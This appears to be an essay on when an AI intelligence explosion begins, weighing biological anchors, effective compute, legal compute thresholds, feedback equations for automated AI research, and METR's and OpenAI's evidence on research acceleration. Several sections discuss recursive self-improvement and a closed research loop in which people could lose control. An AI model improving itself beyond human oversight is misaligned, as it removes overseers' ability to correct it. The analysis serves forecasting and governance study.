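In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole method. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and computers use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because we know less about how they use it. Most neurons can fire no more than about 200 times a second, so a brain has to run vast numbers of slow steps in parallel. A chip can perform a billion steps a second, one after another. Some tasks that take a brain an enormous number of operations may therefore take a computer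 very few.

He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at any given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know almost nothing about how much each level of knowledge would require. He thinks they can't estimate it from the brain, since evolution used methods that have little in common with ours.

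Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, defended the forecast as a bound on AI timelines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He returned to this defence in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that if brute-force training at the scale of a brain would work, then by the time someone can afford it, somebody will have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. New methods would make AI arrive earlier than the forecast, so Yudkowsky's expectation of new methods is no reason to think that the forecast is too early. In response to the point about watts, Karnofsky said he would take power consumption seriously if AI got systematically better as it used more power, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at around the power level of an insect. He thinks computation is a better measure because extra power is useful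 mainly for doing more computation.

I think this is a good answer to the comparison with watts, though it does not settle whether the bound itself is sound.

The bound holds only if the brute-force method can reach human-level ability, and Yudkowsky doubted that too. He expected a GPT-style network, scaled to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, to stop improving "at not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He also did not expect the builders of the first human-level AI to use brain-sized models of 3 × 10^14 parameters.

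The first of those guesses has done badly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute, have mostly held, and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. However, this isn't a clean test, because since 2024 developers have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer before they answer, and training compute doesn't include those operations.

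Even a sound upper bound would be a poor marker of an onset, because it gives only the latest possible date. If 10^41 FLOP is certainly enough, transformative AI should arrive before anyone uses that much compute, and perhaps long before.

### Effective compute and the forecast's record

The largest error in the forecast was about how fast algorithms would improve and had little to do with brains. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out.

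Forecasters combine algorithms and hardware in a quantity called effective compute. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines it as

effective compute = quality of software × physical compute.

Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to train a model one year and the same amount to train another the next, but with algorithms that need only a third as many operations for the same result. The second model's effective compute is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the first year's algorithms would have needed to match it.

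Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network, fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise a task that no model can yet do. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Astral Codex Ten puts her rate at about 30% a year and the actual rate at about 200%, meaning that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year.

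Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and effective compute about 10.7-fold, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold. Over five years, the expected rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the actual rate by about 140,000. For the physical compute of leading language models, Epoch AI gives a rate higher than 3.6-fold, about fivefold a year since 2020.

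The correction changes where today's models stand. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. It took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a twentieth of the lifetime anchor's median. Five years of threefold progress make each operation worth 243 operations in 2020, so in Cotra's terms

5 × 10^26 × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Grok 4's effective compute is then twelve times the lifetime median, but only about 1/80 of the short-horizon median and 1/250,000 of the medium-horizon median. With Cotra's own rate of 30% a year, the multiplier would be only 3.7, and Grok 4 would still be below the lifetime median. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run would reach the short-horizon median about two years after Grok 4 and the medium-horizon median after just over five. Part of that growth comes from companies spending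 more every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

World economic growth is far below 30% a year. This is only moderate evidence against the lifetime anchor, because the economy may take years to make use of a capable model. The evidence on the other anchors is harder to interpret. Astral Codex Ten rules out the short-horizon anchor because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and has moved on to tasks that take hours. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

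But this seems too quick, because Cotra's horizon measures how much experience goes into each data point during training, not how long a task the finished model can do. She explicitly allowed that a model might learn mostly from short examples and apply what it learned to long tasks. Models that began by predicting the next token can now work for hours, which if anything offers some support for short horizons. And on the figures above, Grok 4's training compute was still below the level at which the short-horizon anchor gives even odds.

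Effective compute also has a weakness, because it depends on the measured rate of algorithmic progress, which can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, as Astral Codex Ten points out. The rate was slow for AlexNet because researchers had already made the easy improvements. So no single factor converts operations in 2020 into operations in 2025, and a different choice of tasks could raise or lower Grok 4's figure in the table by a large factor.

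### Davidson's takeoff model

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Davidson measures an earlier period, from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Workers receive about half of the world's annual output of $100 trillion, so the 20% starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary.

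In the model, the length of takeoff depends on a distance and a speed. The distance is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do only a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, though he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The speed is how fast effective compute in the largest training run grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending.

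In a simple version of Davidson's model without any help from AI, effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. A more careful simulation of human investment, with further bottlenecks, takes about 12 years. When Davidson lets AI take over more of the work on algorithms and chips as it improves, the time falls to about five years, though the results depend on the returns to research. Across many combinations of assumptions, the median was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years.

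The growth measured since then would shorten the simple version. At 10.7-fold a year, a factor of 10,000 takes 3.9 years even if AI contributes nothing to research. A factor of 10 would take about a year, and a factor of 100 million almost eight.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures. According to Astral Codex Ten, the revised model predicts human-level AI in 2030, while Davidson's median was 2043. The change comes partly from faster growth and partly from Crox's assumption that the models of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the estimated compute needed for full automation. That percentage is very hard to measure, so the new date is less certain than the growth rates behind it.

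The model has other limits, several of which Davidson lists. It leaves out training data, the simulated environments used to train AI, and delays in putting AI to use. It also assumes that enough compute would have produced human-level AI even with the algorithms of 2020, so that later discoveries only reduce the amount of compute needed. If some necessary idea was missing in 2020, effective compute in this sense would not measure how far away human-level AI is.

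The model's milestones for dating a singularity are shares of work that AI can do. The model uses effective compute to estimate how far apart those milestones are, but no particular number of operations is itself a milestone.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute without correcting for algorithmic improvements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Grok 4's training compute is 50 times the European threshold and five times the Californian one.

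The AI Act also mentions parameters in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding text. The recital suggests that a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. A billion is 1/100,000 of the brain-size threshold, and the recital concerns only whether a model can do many different tasks. The European Commission's later guidelines use the 10^23 FLOP criterion instead.

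The two tests can give opposite results. The Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example meets the recital's size threshold but not the compute threshold, while its 600-million-parameter example meets only the compute threshold.

Legislators favor compute partly because a company can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts most developers from the paperwork. A low threshold covers many models that haven't been counted, and Epoch AI warns that the number of published models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times its projections.

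Neither law treats exceeding the compute threshold as proof that a model is dangerous. In the EU, companies can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its benchmark results, number of users and parameter count. In California, the threshold determines which developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and only those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

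A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date in two ways. If the compute used to train leading models grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 17 months, and a threshold that once covered only the largest models soon covers many ordinary ones. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take less than 4 × 10^23 in three years, far below the European threshold for systemic risk. The AI Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Defining the legal threshold in effective compute would address the second problem more directly, but legislators would first have to choose a rate for converting algorithmic gains into compute, and researchers don't agree on one.

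Enforcement depends on companies reporting their own figures. When Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP, some developers had published too little for a direct estimate, so it inferred the compute of their language models from benchmark scores. That is a reasonable way to fill in a database, but these estimates can't be used as evidence that more compute produces more capable models.

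## The view that automated AI research marks the onset

The milestones in Davidson's model are shares of all cognitive work. Many writers think that AI research matters far more than other cognitive work, because it produces better AI. In their view, an intelligence explosion starts when AI does the work of improving AI, whatever the size of the models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend that, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", leads to a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and says that it has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

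The idea is close to Good's, but it only requires a machine that is good at AI research, not one that surpasses people at everything. Such a machine would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### The condition for a runaway loop

Economists use a simple equation to describe how research effort turns into progress. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given set of chips can do with it, and let R be the research effort. Then

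growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of improvement increases with effort. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, R rises with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

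growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

Growth therefore speeds up only if the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Software improves at a steady exponential rate if r equals 1, and keeps improving but ever more slowly if r is below 1.

Small differences in r have large effects. If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. An endless series of doublings would then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 2.9 years at r = 1.2, five years at r = 1 and 15 years at r = 0.7. Real software must have some limit, so the endless series exists only in the equation, but a thousandfold improvement in three years would already be dramatic.

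The condition does not include a parameter count. A model's size can affect R by changing how good its research is and how many copies a company can run. But r depends on how research responds to effort and how quickly the easy ideas run out, so a loop among small models could keep accelerating while a loop among much larger ones slowed down.

Automation would still be a major event if r were below 1. Suppose that AI suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. The growth rate jumps fivefold, then declines as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old level only after software has become about 215 times better. An observer in the first year would see a large acceleration whether r was above or below 1, and could not tell which from the jump alone.

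### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past progress. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then the gains from extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. This means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles about 1.6 times a year. In that case r would be 1.6 if research effort doubled once a year over the same period, and 0.8 if it doubled twice a year.

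Both growth rates are hard to measure. The speed of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the task, and "effort" could mean the number of researchers, their pay, or researchers and computing power together. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted equations of this kind to several types of software and found a value somewhat below 1 for the chess program Stockfish but above 1 for computer vision.

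Eth and Davidson's 2025 Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence and judged that r is probably above 1. A later Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden uses a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. With β = 1, each doubling takes about 1.5 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and about a sixth as long at the top. The range therefore includes both a loop that quickly fades and one that explodes within months.

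The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure corresponds to r, then r is between 0.1 and 0.2, below the whole of Davidson and Houlden's range. One of his reasons is that companies already need exponentially growing resources to keep up the present pace. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

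### Whether scarce compute would stop the loop

The derivation above assumed that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software doesn't produce more chips. How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

One common assumption is that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so R is the square root of their product. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises R by only 41%. This halves the effective value of r, so an r of 1.2 acts like 0.6, and growth speeds up only if r exceeds 2. In the earlier example, a thousandfold improvement would take about 23 years, rather than the 2.9 years it took without a limit on chips.

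Under a stricter assumption, there is a limit to how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose a project needs a week of thinking followed by a week of computation, and neither can replace the other. Infinitely fast thinkers would then finish projects only twice as fast as before.

Eth and Davidson expected limited compute to slow the loop but probably not to prevent it. There are good reasons to think the two-week example is too pessimistic. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments and stop failing ones early. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The second reason holds only if small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers have to test their ideas at close to the scale of the best models, and those models keep growing, the compute needed for a useful experiment may rise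 as fast as the algorithms improve.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether plentiful AI labour could make up for scarce chips. In their baseline model it could, because labour and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing scale of frontier models, labour and compute were complements, so scarce chips would hold back progress. The data can't settle the question because they cover few companies and a period when people did nearly all the research, but they do show that the answer depends largely on how big a useful experiment has to be.

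An episode at OpenAI offers a little more evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, its most advanced class of models, on August 7 for security reasons. Over the next week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on those models fell by 59%, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. The researchers evidently had more experiments to run than their chips could handle, so compute is a real constraint. However, the episode does not show how much faster research would go with more labour and the same chips.

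### Why a certain size might still be necessary

A defender of scale can accept the equation and point out that it applies only to models that can do research. The 26-parameter network described earlier would contribute nothing to R, however many copies a company ran. Perhaps a model must reach a certain size before it can plan an experiment, notice that the result is wrong and work out why. The loop would then need a model of at least that size to start, even though r determines what happens afterwards.

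Automating AI research surely requires some minimum number of parameters at any given time, but that minimum can change. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a dense model's training compute rises with the square of its size. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and the savings reduce model size and training data by the same factor, the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, every year. Over five years, a requirement of 100 trillion parameters would fall to about 6.4 trillion. Better AI researchers would make the minimum fall faster.

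The same chips can run more copies of a smaller model, so a larger model is worth using in a research loop only if its better ideas make up for having fewer copies doing the research.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models for the work.

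METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

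METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, then without AI it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is much less sure of AI's share than of the acceleration.

Larger models could also explain the recent acceleration. Much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came with Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argued that a perhaps fivefold increase in model size might explain the jump better than a feedback loop. Some of Anthropic's figures fit this explanation. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend, while Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, scored only about one point above it. If automated research had been improving all of Anthropic's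 models, one would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too.

Evidence from unreleased models, which METR could access, weakens this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos, but that the newer internal models are not. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A dense model five times larger would normally need 25 times as much training compute, so a surge in size should have made training compute grow faster. Size may well explain much of the spring jump, but it explains the following months less well.

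The measurement has other weaknesses. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Another weakness is that the index covers tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration, which seemed to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of models that compute for longer before they answer. Those models can't easily explain METR's result, because its baseline period already includes a year of them. But Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to verify, and this applies equally to METR's result. Benchmarks measure such tasks badly, and choosing which research idea to pursue is one of them.

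Outsiders also have to take much of the report on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. Before METR had reached any conclusion, the company withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between making its models more capable and making them safer. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well, so the data most relevant to the dispute about compute are not public.

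### From a doubled pace to a compounding loop

Doubling the pace of progress would require a much larger increase in research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The estimate starts from the growth of effective compute. If the algorithms alone improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double that growth. Labour is only one of the inputs to better algorithms. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers must work at the square of that rate, or about four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

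Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about twelve. The agreement is suggestive, but people judge their own productivity badly, and METR had already criticised Anthropic's staff surveys. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from the rate at which Anthropic's staff produce code, which by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the 2021–2024 rate. Under each of several standard economic models, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

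Cotra's numbers support two opposite readings. If AI already multiplies research labour by ten, it is doing much of the work of improving AI, and the feedback loop exists. But if this extra labour only doubles the pace of progress, labour has weak returns, much as Naam argues. The outcome then depends on whether the multiplier keeps growing. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

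Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, asks whether the change at Anthropic is a single jump or a process that feeds on itself. In the equation, a single jump in R can double the growth rate whatever the value of r. Evidence that r exceeds 1 would have to show the growth rate rising repeatedly as the software improves, without faster growth in compute or staff. One year of scores with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too short and noisy to show that. METR's findings are fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one company, but only weak evidence that the growth rate will keep rising on its own.

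### What OpenAI's agents can and cannot do

OpenAI has published more about the individual tasks that make up research. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. In September the company said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

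In November, OpenAI published another report with the same main title, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a finished model.

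Such differences matter because the tasks that AI can't do come to determine the pace of research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. OpenAI, discussing its own data, also expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottlenecks. In its September figures, high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record can't be attributed to agents alone.

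The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that people will remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task they can specify. In comments on a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks differs from automating them, that automating tasks differs from automating the whole process, and that even an automated process may not speed up progress. People would still do the work between the tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. Narayanan cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster.

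METR's result counts against the last of these steps, since the pace of benchmark progress at Anthropic seems to have risen. The argument about the work between tasks is stronger. METR itself found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Narayanan also thinks a fully closed research loop would be a better target for regulation than a compute threshold, because that is when people could lose control of the process.

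### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has made automated research a formal marker. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company's safety policy gives two ways of reaching its threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, does not seem close to that. The second is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would otherwise have done in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

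Because the threshold requires further acceleration, it is close to the condition that r exceeds 1. Without this requirement, a company could reach the threshold through a single burst of progress that then faded. In its May review of Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before AI fully automated it. The option of a doubling addresses this criticism, since anyone who waited for full automation might recognise the onset very late.

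Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on November 10 before selling shares to the public, announced that it had reached the threshold. The policy requires only that the company expect a doubling. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said that it had not relied on observations of current ones. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them, and the company's forecasts are among the material that METR could not publish. Anthropic has a commercial interest in appearing to lead the field, but the announcement is not simply an advertisement, because reaching the threshold also commits the company to extra security and reporting.

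Anthropic has reason to rely on expectations, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. The company admitted in the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. The difficulty had already arisen in August, when Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July 15. METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

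Better measurements may not settle such cases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who test public models for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that further progress hardly shows. Nobody can distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2 with data this noisy, so even researchers with access to Anthropic's internal records could not say in which month its progress doubled.

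## The view that there is no onset to mark

Some writers hold that the singularity has no starting date. If they are right, any threshold, whether in parameters, training compute or the pace of research, is arbitrary because the process is continuous. Researchers also could not date the doubling of Anthropic's progress, but noisy data may explain that.

### Exponential growth has no bend

In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (excerpted in The Kurzweil Library), Kurzweil wrote that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which exponential growth becomes noticeable. Soon afterwards, he said, growth becomes explosive.

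But an exponential curve has no knee. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, and someone plots it on a linear scale just tall enough for the latest value, the line stays close to the bottom until it reaches about 1% of the chart's height, and then seems to take off.

| Length of the chart | Latest value | When the line reaches 1% of the height |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,024 | Year 3.4 |
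| 20 years | About 1 million | Year 13.4 |
| 30 years | About 1.1 billion | Year 23.4 |

The apparent bend always comes 6.6 years before the right-hand edge, because a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings. Someone who drew the chart in year 20 would put the bend in year 13. On a chart drawn ten years later, the line at year 13 would be at a hundred-thousandth of the chart's height, too low to see.

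The same applies to parameter counts. If the largest models doubled in size every year, they would double in the year they passed 10^14 parameters, just as in the years before and after. The growth gives no reason to choose 10^14 as the onset over 10^13 or 10^15.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued more generally, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), that exponential growth looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends, so a person drawing the graph in 1800 would also have thought the singularity was about to happen. Part of his case rests on a chart of major historical events with two logarithmic axes. Kurzweil objected in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis. He was right about that chart, but the table above uses ordinary years and the bend still moves. Kurzweil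 also conceded the main point, that an exponential looks the same everywhere and the singularity "is not a discrete event".

Kurzweil's remaining defence is that equal growth can have unequal consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve looked the same but the effects on the world were far greater. So a level can matter even if the curve does not single it out. This helps a defender of the brain-size threshold, who takes the level from anatomy and not from the curve. But Kurzweil's example does not supply a threshold, because the network became important to the public somewhere between 80,000 nodes and many millions, and it would make no sense to pick an exact number.

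In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman described the singularity as happening "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". If that is right, his announcement the following year that we are now in the singularity can only mean that he thinks change has become fast enough to deserve the name, not that it has reached a special point on the curve.

Smooth growth in one thing can still cause an abrupt change in another. For example, water cools steadily and then freezes at 0 °C. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on a 2026 repost of Kelly's essay. Someone who appears to be Kelly replied, accepting the objection and adding that such a transition could come any day. The argument from exponential growth therefore shows that the rise in parameter counts has no special point, but not that the abilities of models have none.

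### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Some kinds of growth do have a special date. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, repeats an illustration by Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Suppose AIs as capable as people take over the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year by the calendar, the third six months, and so on:

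2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

After four years the speed would be infinite. The feedback equation for AI research gives growth of this type when r is greater than 1.

Yet no particular speed marks the date. After ten doublings the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and 34 hours remain. After 20 they are about a million times as fast, and two minutes remain. The curve passes every finite level before the date, so an observer could at most use a level to work out how much time was left, and only if they already knew the shape of the curve. Real machines would also stop following the curve at some point because, as Hutter acknowledges, the laws of physics probably rule out infinite speed.

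Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, works out such a date from a switch between two kinds of growth. Let A be the level of AI, I the level of human intelligence and k a constant. While people do the research, A grows exponentially:

dA/dt = k × I × A.

Once A reaches I, the machines do the research, and A takes the place of I:

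dA/dt = k × A².

In this second equation, A becomes infinite 1/(k × I) years after the switch, where k × I is the annual growth rate before the switch. If A doubles every 18 months, the rate is 0.46 a year and the wait is about 2.2 years. If people start 100 times as capable as machines, the machines need about ten years to catch up, which puts the singularity about 12 years away. Kendiukhov offers these numbers only as an illustration, using processor speed to stand for intelligence.

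The model contains a threshold that could be called the onset, the level at which machines match people. That level matters only because machines take over the research there. Kendiukhov adds that the faster growth could start earlier if AI turned out to be better at developing AI than at other things.

The model also suggests a warning sign that involves no threshold. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line, while growth that would reach infinity in a finite time bends upwards. Forecasters can look for that bend, though it doesn't guarantee that growth will stay on the curve. The world's population followed a curve of this kind until about 1970 and then fell below it.

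### What participants would notice

Hutter is more interested in who would notice an explosion. He considers a society of software minds, perhaps copies of human brains, living in a simulated world. He calls them insiders and the biological people who watch them outsiders. If engineers moved the whole simulation to computers 1,000 times as fast, the minds and their surroundings would speed up together. A project that used to take the insiders a year would still take a year by their own clocks, but only about nine hours would pass outside. The insiders could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to have slowed down.

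Outsiders could follow the acceleration by recording events inside the society and replaying them slowly, but only until their equipment could no longer keep up. An efficient society would also compress its information, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter doubts that outsiders would by then connect what they saw with intelligence, and asks whether an explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

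Any rate of progress used as a marker therefore depends on whose time it is measured in. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses calendar time, but insiders who measured progress against their own sped-up years might find no acceleration. Parameter count has a real advantage as a marker here, because insiders and outsiders would count the same number.

However, neither group could tell from the count whether intelligence had exploded. Hutter points out that speed and intelligence are hard to separate but are not the same. If two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is not clearly more intelligent. An exascale computer running an old program may just produce the old answers sooner. If the extra computing power goes into adding minds, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might.

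The argument applies only loosely to people today. Hutter calls the scenarios caricatures, and the insiders in them notice nothing only because everything around them speeds up equally. Human researchers think no faster than they did in 2020, but their tools have become much faster, so they can notice the difference. Kelly suggested that people may miss a transition even without a simulation, as the first speakers of a language presumably did. Anthropic was late to recognize its own acceleration, which gives this some support, but the company did notice, with the help of benchmark scores. That is a reason to distrust impressions and keep good records, but it does little to weaken the case for markers.

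### Whether intelligence is a quantity

Talk of an intelligence explosion assumes that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has shown this. He draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who holds that a quantity must not only put things in order but also have amounts made up of smaller amounts, as lengths are. IQ scores fail this test. They record how far a person is from a group's average, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. Brock compares them to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, though each is only one step higher on the scale.

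A scale that only ranks things can't distinguish an explosion from steady progress. Hutter gives an example from chess, in which perfect play counts as an intelligence of 1 and a program's intelligence I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year. If someone measures the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead, its score is 2 after half the year, 10 after nine tenths of it, and infinite at the end. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, but both rank programs in the same order.

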